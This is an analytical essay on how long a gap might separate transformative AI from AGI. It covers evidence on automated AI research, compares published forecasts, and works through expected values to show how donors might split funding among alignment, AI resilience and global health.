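Uneven abilities are a better reason to expect a long gap. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that language models can solve complex mathematical problems but struggle with "some very dumb problems". *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers a partial explanation. AI agents do well where they can test ideas cheaply, as in searching for better prompts, and worse where each test is slow and expensive, as in training a large model from scratch. Much human work gives feedback just as slowly. A head teacher who changes how a school teaches reading may wait years to learn whether it worked. If AI can't learn such work by trial and error, the gap could last until somebody finds another way to train it.

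People also argue for a long gap because technology diffuses slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor described. But this argument can easily work the other way, because slow diffusion delays the *effects* of AI, and so the start of the gap, while companies can keep improving their models. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly separates better models from their wider effects on society. If AI needs thirty years to transform the economy but only ten to become general, AGI would come first and exist for a long time before it changed very much.

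Slow diffusion lengthens the gap only if it also slows AI research. It might, because AI companies buy chips with their revenue and with money from investors who expect more revenue later. Local opposition to data centres could also slow research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite a report that such opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

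### How automated research could close the gap

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would follow. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the modern version, in which AI systems do AI research and train smarter models, which then train smarter models still. They note that two influential essays by former OpenAI researchers, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, projected superintelligence by this route, one by the end of the decade and the other in 2027. The route has four steps:

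1. AI becomes very good at writing code, running experiments and improving algorithms, though it remains mediocre at much else.
2. The company that built it puts it to work in its own laboratory.
3. Algorithms improve faster, and each new model is a better researcher than the last.
4. Some of these improvements supply the abilities that earlier models lacked, until one model is general.

If the last three steps took a year or two, AGI would arrive in an economy that had hardly changed. Yet the process starts with a system that is strong in a single domain. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from "broad" ones, which produce economic output. In their model, only the narrow capabilities determine whether algorithms improve at an accelerating rate, so an AI could start the acceleration without having broad capabilities.

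The fourth step is the least certain. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, because AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer. AI could then make breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry while progressing slowly in messier fields. If those breakthroughs changed the world enough, society would be in the gap, possibly for a long time. But narrow progress could also spill over into other fields. An AI working only to raise its benchmark scores might discover, for instance, how to learn from very few examples and keep learning after its release, which would help it in almost every kind of work. Automated research is therefore a reason to expect a short gap only to the extent that such spillovers are likely.

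The acceleration could also stop early. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power. If AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient and can't help with the other, the computing power needed falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency doesn't quite double. Cunningham and colleagues call such short-lived accelerations "growth spurts". Some improvements also have a limit. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

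Then there are the things research needs besides ideas. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs, so a flood of automated researchers might have to queue for chips. Some better algorithms also help only very large models. In an extreme case that the paper describes,

capability = (the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute) × training compute

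Once algorithm quality exceeds training compute, better algorithms add nothing until the company builds more data centres, so the software loop would move no faster than construction.

Two of the paper's authors wrote in a note for METR that they did not find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That seems the right conclusion from theory alone. Estimating how likely the short route is requires measurements of what AI already contributes to AI research.

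### How much AI research AI already does

The best-known measurement comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, which introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least collaborated, which means doing large parts of a task under close direction. It was fully autonomous in none of the areas measured.

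The rise is striking, but Anthropic used Claude to measure Claude's own contribution, which is an obvious weakness of the index. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, says the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude judged the level of automation. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of any standard method for comparing companies.

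Even a perfect index of this kind would be a poor measure of research speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly, nothing else changed and no task could replace another, research would go only 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. It could go much faster if AI also sped up the other 74%, or no faster if people spent the time they saved on checking. At Anthropic, Claude already produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a growing role for AI in research does not by itself demonstrate sustained self-improvement.

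In September, Anthropic had still found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed two months later. AP reports that METR's researchers analysed internal data over about 11 weeks, interviewed staff, and concluded that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the 1.9-fold speed-up, but had no decisive evidence.

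METR was confident that growth in training compute was not the cause. It was less sure how far the result extends. The speed-up might apply only to "well-specified tasks", which a computer can grade, and not to messier ones, or Anthropic might have underestimated its earlier progress. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and said that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to determine. He summarised METR's view as being that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that the pace might well accelerate further.

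This is better evidence than the index because outsiders did the analysis and measured progress instead of participation. However, METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so nobody else can check METR's reasoning. The caveat about well-specified tasks also matters a great deal for the gap, because a doubling confined to such tasks would be what Cunningham and colleagues mean by a narrow acceleration.

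### Whether the loop sustains itself

Progress might double in speed and then settle at the new pace, or it might go on accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration "self-sustaining" if AI could keep it going without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or training compute. In their model, this requires:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

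The return to research is the percentage by which the efficiency of algorithms rises when research effort rises by 1%. They set it at 1, because efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Past data suggest that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. The loop sustains itself if those points raise research effort enough to double efficiency again. That requires research effort to rise by about 15% per point.

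They estimate the actual increase from the change since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave programmers little or no measurable help. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold, which would have required research to become more than nine times as productive.

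Both facts are uncertain. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, so the true figure may be lower than 9%. But 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI became steadily more useful, so the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite two further signs that the loop is strengthening: AI had come to make better research decisions than people in 64% of Anthropic's comparisons, and OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

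A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. At 9% per point, each round of improvement leads to another that is a little under 0.6 times as large, so the rounds die out. But if companies kept adding staff and chips at the usual rate, the combined effect of the rounds in this model would eventually make algorithms improve more than twice as fast as they would without the loop. The near-doubling that METR found is therefore compatible with a loop that is still too weak to sustain itself. A second doubling soon after the first would be much stronger evidence of a short gap.

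Anthropic has described how the world might look if the loop stayed below the threshold. The Decoder reports that the company sketched three futures: progress stalls, AI makes people vastly more productive while they keep control of its direction, or AI improves itself without them. In the second, a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic believes it is on that path, which resembles a long gap.

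### Forecasts of different events

Published forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because people are forecasting different things. Metaculus has separate questions about "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system". In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked AI experts and people with excellent forecasting records about AGI under a far more demanding definition. Cunningham and colleagues cite a forecast by Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, about AI that builds AI.

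| Forecast | What has to happen | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a typed Turing test, a mathematics exam, a test of ambiguous sentences and an old video game | August 2028 (as of July 2026) |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a harder Turing test, answers exam questions, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 (as of July 2026) |
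| Clark | An AI system could build its own successor without human help | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI outdoes the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 |

The four-year gap between the two Metaculus dates probably comes mostly from their different definitions, since similar crowds answer both questions on the same site. Some of the delay may come from the model car, which requires a skilful robot and has little to do with whether AI can do research or run a company. The AI Futures Project forecasts another event, an "automated coder" that could replace all the programmers at an AI company. That system would come at the start of the short route, and it would not have to be general.

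The much later dates from the Forecasting Research Institute depend heavily on the word "every". An AI that outdid professionals in 95% of office occupations would not count, although it could transform the economy. Someone could therefore accept 2050 as the date of AGI in this sense and still expect AI to transform society well over a decade earlier, in the 2030s. The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts' median probability of that was 80%, so a conditional median of 2050 implies a chance of roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by that year.

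Some of the disagreement remains even when everyone forecasts the same event. In an August 2025 METR survey, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that the growth rate of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. The median expert gave it 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. Both figures look rather low now that METR has found a near-doubling in a related measure at one company, with three years to go.

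None of these forecasters was asked how long the gap would last, and a donor can't work it out by subtracting one date from another. Suppose someone thinks fast progress would bring transformation in 2030 and AGI in 2031, while slow progress would bring them in 2045 and 2065. The gap would then be either one year or twenty years. If both cases are equally likely, the average is 10.5 years, but a plan designed for a ten-year gap would suit neither case. It would be more useful to ask forecasters for the chance that the gap lasts less than two years, or more than ten.

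### Whether AGI has already arrived

Some people think AGI is already here. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) quotes him as also calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

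Huang had made a similar claim earlier, with a modest definition. According to R&D World, he had in mind an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia at zero. His claim was about AI that can do something impressive once, which is far short of the full range of human cognitive work.

Astra's most discussed result is on ARC-AGI-3, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize. The test puts an AI in unfamiliar environments without instructions, so it has to explore, work out the goal and plan its actions. Astra's score varied with the harness, which is the software that passes information between a model and the test. It scored 62.7% with a standard harness that ARC Prize uses for every company's models, and 99.9% with one that preserves Astra's reasoning from one request to the next.

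The lower figure is the right one for comparing Astra with its rivals. The higher one is arguably a better guide to what Astra can do in practice, since customers can also give it software that suits it. But even a perfect score would show only that an AI can quickly learn to solve small, self-contained problems. The test does not cover projects that last for months, or work whose quality only becomes clear much later. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

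Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, argued in an October 2025 lecture that they are "deeply flawed imitators" that people mistake for minds. He also thought that extra data and computing power had begun to improve them less. Progress since then has been fast, which counts against concluding from his argument that AI was about to stall. It does not directly refute his narrower point about scaling, because METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up at Anthropic. In September 2026, Marcus still denied that Astra was AGI.

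Marcus's complaint about imitation, like Ruthenis's argument about flowcharts, has little bearing on definitions of AGI that count only what a system can do. A 2026 comment in *Nature*, quoted in *Well, That Happened Fast*, defined AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and concluded that researchers had already built it.

Present systems probably don't meet the definition in OpenAI's own charter, though, because it requires a high degree of autonomy. Claude did not work with full autonomy in any of the areas of AI research that Anthropic measured in August. Astra might do better, but if a leading model still needs supervision in the field its makers know best, it would be surprising if a rival could do most other jobs alone. So AGI has arrived by some definitions but not others. An organisation that promised to change its strategy "when AGI arrives" would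 now have to choose a definition to know whether to act.

### What to measure instead

A donor who wants to know how long the gap will last would learn more from how each new model affects the speed of AI research. If research productivity kept rising by clearly more than 15% for each point on the Epoch index, and the gains spread beyond research, the gap would probably be short or absent. To estimate the effect, a company could randomly assign research teams either the newest model or the previous one and compare their progress. That would be more reliable than asking staff how productive they feel.

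The speed of research matters less if the gains stay within mathematics and software. One way to check whether they do is to compare AI's progress on well-specified and messy tasks, a distinction METR draws. If AI improves at similar rates on both, narrow progress is spreading to other kinds of work, and general systems may follow soon. If it improves quickly on tasks that a computer can grade but barely improves at, say, managing a building project or negotiating a contract, a long gap becomes more likely.

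Whether the gap has begun depends on the economy, so measurements of finished work are more relevant than test scores. One useful figure would be the cost of having AI complete a three-month project without help, compared with the wages of people who could do it. When AI becomes cheaper for most such projects in a large industry, that industry has a reason to change even if the same AI is useless elsewhere. Knowing how many people AI systems still need to keep their hardware running would help us judge how close the permanent harms are.

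Ordinary benchmarks make poor triggers for decisions because AI systems reach the top scores so quickly. Stanford HAI (2026), a research institute that publishes a yearly review of AI, found that this now happens within months on tests meant to stay hard for years. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score was below 1% in March 2026. Prices, project lengths and rates of progress have no top score, so they can stay informative for longer. Progress on messy tasks would probably be the best guide to the length of the gap, but it is expensive to track because people have to grade the work and may need months to find out whether it was any good.

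## How priorities change under each answer

Donors have to choose projects before anyone knows when AGI will arrive. They can start by asking what they would fund in each of three possible futures for the next ten years: AGI arrives and transforms society, AI transforms society while still lacking many human abilities, or neither happens. In the second and third futures, AGI could still arrive later, for example in 2045.

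### Priorities in three futures

The table rates each kind of work for a donor who cares about both people alive today and future generations. The ratings are rough judgements, and another donor could reasonably change several of them.

| Kind of work | AGI soon | Transformative but non-general AI | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment of general agents | Very high | Moderate if AGI is likely to follow, otherwise low | Low, apart from preparing for later AGI |
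| Biosecurity and cyber defence | High | Very high | Moderate, because natural pandemics and human hackers remain |
| Limits on concentrated power | Very high, because a seizure of power could be permanent | High, especially for surveillance and weapons | Moderate |
| Better collective reasoning | High if it helps before AGI arrives | High, with more time to spread | Moderate |
| Welfare of AI systems | Possibly very high | Uncertain | Low |
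| Global health | Best for benefits that arrive quickly | Best for quick benefits and for delivering new treatments | Keeps its full value |
| Farmed animals | Best for reforms that take effect within a few years | Best for laws and attitudes that affect new farming technology | Long campaigns keep their value |
| Saving to give later | Disputed: returns could be enormous, but the money might come too late | Depends on returns and on how crowded AI work becomes | An ordinary choice between returns and present needs |

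Alignment research on general agents loses the most value if AGI is not near, because a takeover requires an AI with broad abilities and autonomy. Some of the research would still help people control less general agents, and some would help with later AGI. Its remaining value depends on how long the middle future lasts. In the discussion of Ord's *Broad Timelines*, one commenter thought AI might do most paid work for at least a few years while still falling short of people in some ways. Another replied that AI this capable would speed up the thinking needed to improve algorithms about a hundredfold, so ten years of it would take five weeks. This second commenter thought those five weeks, plus a month of training, would be enough to produce vastly superhuman AI. If the second commenter is right, alignment is urgent in the middle future too.

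The priority of biosecurity and cyber defence changes much less, since both help against ordinary threats as well as against a misaligned AGI that might use a pathogen or a cyberattack. In the comments on its Cross-Cause Fund, Rethink Priorities suggested that protective equipment might therefore hold its value better than some other projects, and that a later version of its model might give biosecurity its own discount for AI.

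Limiting concentrated power matters whether transformative AI arrives soon or later. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. If the United States dominates, Taylor puts the risk of a coup there at about 22% for 2027, 10% for 2035 and 7% for 2045. Slower change would give institutions more time to prepare. But her estimate of the worldwide risk that fewer than 20 people end up with nearly all resources stays between 20% and 25%, because she thinks China is more likely to dominate later and that extreme concentration of power would be more likely if it did. These are guesses, but they suggest that safeguards within American AI companies are most urgent if AGI is near.

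Work on better collective reasoning takes time to have an effect. If a tool for negotiating treaties takes eight years to win governments' trust, it could be very useful in the middle future but too late for AGI in 2030. It is harder to say how the priority of AI welfare would change, because nobody knows which systems, if any, can suffer. A narrow system might have experiences even if an AGI had none. AGI would still make the question more pressing, because companies could run huge numbers of copies and governments would have to decide quickly how to treat them. According to Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*, the Cross-Cause Fund may later cover AI welfare but doesn't yet.

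A government can also look for measures that work in many futures. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, describes five scenarios, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. CFG's *AI Preparedness* selects twenty policy options for Europe that perform well in all five. This approach avoids arguing about how likely each scenario is, but a policy that does fairly well in every scenario can be much worse than the best policy for the most likely one.

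### A worked comparison

Suppose a donor thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI soon, a 40% chance of transformative AI that isn't general, and a 30% chance of neither. She can fund alignment of general agents, global health, or broad AI resilience. Resilience here includes biosecurity, cyber defence, limits on concentrated power and better collective reasoning. The first three columns show invented values for how much good one unit of resources would do in each future.

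| | AGI soon (30%) | Transformative but non-general AI (40%) | Neither (30%) | Expected value | Expected value without AGI soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment of general agents | 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 3.46 | 0.66 |
| Broad AI resilience | 6 | 5 | 0.8 | 4.04 | 3.20 |
| Global health | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

The expected value of alignment, for instance, is 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 3.46. If the donor rules out AGI within ten years, the chances of the other two futures rise to 4/7 and 3/7, since their ratio is still 4 to 3. The expected value of alignment then falls to (4 × 1 + 3 × 0.2) ÷ 7 = 0.66.

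Resilience comes first whether or not AGI is near. Alignment is four times as valuable as global health if AGI is near, but less valuable than global health if it isn't. So whether AGI is near affects whether this donor should fund alignment before global health, but not whether she should fund some kind of AI work first.

Her ranking depends heavily on how much resilience is worth in the middle future. If that value is r, then without near-term AGI resilience beats global health only when

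(4r + 3 × 0.8) ÷ 7 > (4 × 0.8 + 3 × 1) ÷ 7

which simplifies to r > 0.95. Below 0.95, ruling out AGI puts global health first. The donor's figure is 5, so she could be wrong by a factor of five and still prefer resilience. But 0.95 is not absurdly low. Resilience might be worth that little if less general AI transformed the economy without creating many new dangers, or if governments and companies were already paying for the most useful defences.

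### What it is worth to know the answer

If the donor could find out before giving whether AGI was near, she would fund alignment if it was and resilience if it was not. On average she would do 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 3.20 = 5.24 units of good for each unit of resources. Without the answer she would fund resilience and do 4.04, so knowing the answer would add 1.20. She could give up almost 23% of her budget to get the answer and still do more good than by choosing without it.

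Learning whether either kind of AI will arrive is worth only 0.06. There is a 30% chance she would learn that neither will, and she would then gain 0.2 by switching from resilience, worth 0.8 in that future, to global health, worth 1. If she learned that one of them would arrive, she would keep funding resilience.

All of the 1.20 comes from the chance to switch from resilience to alignment, so a question can be worth answering even if the answer would never move money from AI to global health. The next table varies the value of resilience in the middle future and holds the other values fixed.

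| Value of resilience in the middle future | First choice now | First choice without AGI soon | Value of learning whether AGI is near |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Resilience | Resilience | 1.20 |
| 2 | Alignment | Resilience | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | Alignment | Global health | 0.16 |

The choice between AI work and global health depends on AGI only in the last row, where knowing the answer is least valuable. A donor who funds alignment and is wrong about AGI does 0.66 units of good per unit of resources instead of 0.89, a small loss compared with the 10 units she would have achieved if she had been right.

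These results change for a donor who values global health more. If health were worth five times as much in every future, its expected value would be 4.15, just ahead of resilience. She would still switch to alignment if she knew AGI was near, and learning whether it was near would be worth 1.95. Learning whether either kind of AI would arrive would be worth 1.15 instead of 0.06, because she would now fund resilience if she knew one was coming.

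The ranking also depends on the value of alignment in the middle future. If that value is above 1.4 instead of 1, alignment stays ahead of global health when the donor rules out near-term AGI. If it is above 2.45, alignment already ranks first before she learns anything. A donor who expects AGI soon after the ten years end could easily choose a value that high.

With the original values, alignment also overtakes resilience once the chance of AGI soon rises above about 39%. Published forecasts fall on both sides of that threshold. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, from February 2026, the median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, which would put alignment first. But as one commenter pointed out, people who think AGI is far off are less likely to become leaders in AI safety, so the survey probably leans towards early dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's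 experts, who used a stricter definition, expected AGI much later, and a donor relying on their forecast would put resilience first.

No forecast can establish for certain whether AGI is near. Suppose that new measurements of AI research have a one in three chance of raising the donor's probability of AGI soon to 50%, and will otherwise lower it to 20%. She would switch to alignment only at 50%, so the measurements are worth about 0.24, a fifth of the value of a certain answer. Measurements that could only move her probability to 35% or 25% would be worth nothing for this choice, because she would fund resilience either way.

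Rethink Priorities makes a bolder claim for this kind of research: when hundreds of millions of dollars are at stake, spending the money 0.001% more effectively could justify $1 million of modelling. The arithmetic seems wrong, since 0.001% of $500 million is $5,000. A 0.2% improvement would pay for the modelling, which is still a modest requirement given how much causes differ in effectiveness. *AI as Normal Technology* also recommends that governments make reducing uncertainty a major goal of AI policy.

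That essay also warns that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence could do harm if AI turns out to be normal. The worked example leaves out this possible harm. A campaign worth 10 if AGI is near, −5 in the middle future and 0.2 otherwise would have an average value of only 1.06, far below that of resilience.

### Why a large funder should diversify

The donor in the example should put everything into resilience only if her money is too small to use up the best opportunities. Suppose that, as in Cotton-Barratt's model of AI safety work, the next dollar does half as much good in a field with twice the money. A funder who was the only source of money would then do the most good by dividing it in proportion to the expected values:

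| | Share of budget now | Share without AGI soon |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment of general agents | 42% | 14% |
| Broad AI resilience | 48% | 67% |
| Global health | 10% | 19% |

Ruling out AGI would move more than a quarter of this budget out of alignment and nearly double the share for global health, but resilience would remain the top priority.

Most funders share their field with others, and the value of the next dollar depends on total spending. A funder should therefore first find out what the others are spending, then fund whatever is furthest below its ideal share. If governments already spend heavily on cyber defence but almost nothing on preventing AI-enabled coups, the next dollar for resilience should probably go to preventing coups. These gaps may close. *We need unhobbled donors* predicts that a large amount of money will reach AI safety slowly and unevenly, and urges independent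 donors to fund neglected projects before that money arrives.

People choosing a career can diversify much less than a funder can, so personal fit matters more to them. At the original probabilities, someone who would be 1.2 times as productive in alignment as in resilience should choose alignment. If she ruled out near-term AGI, she would have to be almost five times as productive in alignment to make the same choice. An experienced alignment researcher might be, but a student choosing a first job almost certainly would not be.

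Donors also differ about risk. In *How the Donor Compass model works*, Rethink Priorities applies the model behind its fund to several hypothetical donors. One counts only people, gives a tenth of full weight to anything more than 500 years away, and maximises expected value. In the model, some funds that reduce the risk of extinction add about 10³² years of future human life. Even a tenth of that far exceeds any benefit to people alive today, so this donor's first $10 million all goes to a biosecurity fund. With $100 million, diminishing returns change the split to 60% for biosecurity and 40% for nuclear safety. The AI fund scores only about a tenth as high as either and receives nothing.

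Another donor shares these values but largely ignores the most optimistic 2.5% of outcomes. The biosecurity, nuclear and AI funds get nearly all their expected benefit from those outcomes. Without them, all three funds do harm on average in the model, so the whole $10 million goes to GiveWell. This helps explain why a larger AI discount on other causes barely changed the split of the Cross-Cause Fund. A donor who expects an AI fund to do harm won't choose it even if GiveWell becomes far less effective.

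A donor who is unsure which attitude to risk is right may fund several causes or only one, depending on how they combine the attitudes. Suppose the donor has $10 million and gives 80% credence to the cautious attitude and 20% to the risk-neutral one. If each attitude controls a matching share of the money, GiveWell gets $8 million and biosecurity gets $2 million. If the donor averages the scores, biosecurity gets everything, because its risk-neutral score is so large that it dominates the average even at a 20% weight. The choice between these two methods can matter more than any plausible forecast of AGI.

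Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* also lets donors give each fund a multiplier for the effects of AI other than extinction. The multiplier is below 1 if they expect AI to make the fund less effective and above 1 if they expect AI to make it more effective. In the worked example, the multiplier for global health would be 0.83, since health work is worth 1 if neither kind of AI arrives and averages 0.83 across the three futures. This average is enough to decide how to divide money today, but donors need a separate value for each future, as in the example, to find out whether their priorities depend on near-term AGI.

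### Concentrating on the futures where work matters most

Even someone who thinks AGI is probably decades away might concentrate on the chance that it comes soon, if preparing for that case does much more good. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord recommends that governments and academics hedge by giving early AI somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be going further and betting on short timelines.

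Ord's forecast shows why such a bet could be a mistake. He thinks a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time. A book project therefore keeps about 80% of its value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for AI.

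In a reply, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that most people should still focus on short timelines. He gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years. He also argued that early AGI is more neglected and more dangerous, and that it is easier to plan for because less of the world will have changed. He thought that work aimed at early AGI usually remains useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at late AGI transfers less well to early AGI. If he is right about that, alignment could be worth much more than 1 in the middle future of the worked example.

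Forethought objects that a large reduction in risk is not enough to make a future the best one to work on. The value of reducing the risk of AI takeover is

reduction in risk × value of the future if no takeover happens

MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the second term. Taylor judged the future to be worth 29% more if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 instead of 2027, and MacAskill judged it to be worth 54% more. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore be worth as much as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. They think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well reduce risk by that much more if automation comes in 2027. Funders probably can't, because new organisations need time to hire and grow, so MacAskill and Taylor advise funders to aim at dates closer to 2035.

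For work that improves the future in other ways, the value is

improvement × chance that no takeover happens

MacAskill and Taylor think this chance is higher if AGI comes later, and they tentatively advise people who do such work to aim at dates around 2045. That advice seems doubtful for people trying to prevent coups in the United States, because Taylor estimates that the risk of a coup there is three times as high for 2027 as for 2045. MacAskill and Taylor also admit that on another day they might have estimated that the future is worth most if AGI comes early. None of their three dates covers a world in which AI research is never fully automated, so the note is better evidence about how to prepare for AGI than about whether to prioritise it.

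Two people with the same forecast might reasonably plan for different timelines. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggests that staff at leading AI companies and people in key government jobs should focus more on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones. A funder can support work on both short and long timelines.

However, applying the argument about influence twice would be a mistake. The 10 for alignment in the worked example is the good that a unit of resources does if AGI is near, so it should already include how neglected the work is and how much difference it can make. A donor who then gave the near-term AGI scenario extra weight because she had more influence there would be double-counting that advantage.

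### Saving to give later

If AGI is near, money saved today might be worth far more in a few years, or it might be worth nothing. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* summarises a conversation in which MacAskill and Tom Davidson argued that large donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion. They thought investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold by then. Donors could also hire huge numbers of AI workers, which would remove one of the main obstacles to expanding a good organisation.

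*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, from the funding platform Manifund, replies that other donors' money would grow too, because much of it is already in shares of AI companies. Suppose a donor can provide half of all philanthropic funding today with $1 billion. If she waits until she has $10 billion, total giving might have reached $1 trillion a year, and her share would be 1%. If her influence is proportional to her share of funding, she would have lost 98% of it. That assumption may be too pessimistic, since AI workers might create more good projects than even a trillion dollars could fund.

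New organisations also need several years to learn what works and earn trust. MacAskill partly shares this concern, and worries that philanthropy may depend on real-world learning that no amount of AI labour can speed up. According to Manifund, a draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, while Manifund preferred 30 to 50%.

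Part of the disagreement is about whether AGI is a deadline for donations. Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, assumed that money would stop mattering after the singularity, so he tried to spread his donations evenly over the years before it. MacAskill and Davidson expect money to matter most during the intelligence explosion. A commenter on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* thought money would do little good by then, because people would be dead, have already lost, or be winning with plenty of funding.

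The case for saving is weaker if AGI is not near. Forethought notes that investments in today's leading AI companies look best on short timelines, because over a longer period a slump or new competitors could wipe out much of their value. Rethink Priorities accordingly advises people to give more now if they think transformative AI is unlikely within a decade. But *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a model in which donors should hold back spending on safety research if AGI is very unlikely this decade. The two recommendations are compatible. A donor who expects AGI in 2050 has less reason to delay gifts to global health in the hope of enormous returns, but can wait to fund research that nobody will need for twenty years.

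As a rule of thumb, Rethink Priorities suggests that donors give at least 2 to 8% of their money over the whole period before transformative AI, and more if they are concerned about AI safety. According to the summary of MacAskill and Davidson's conversation, the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, presumably because someone with $5,000 a year can give it all to the best project available today, while someone with $5 billion would run out of good opportunities.
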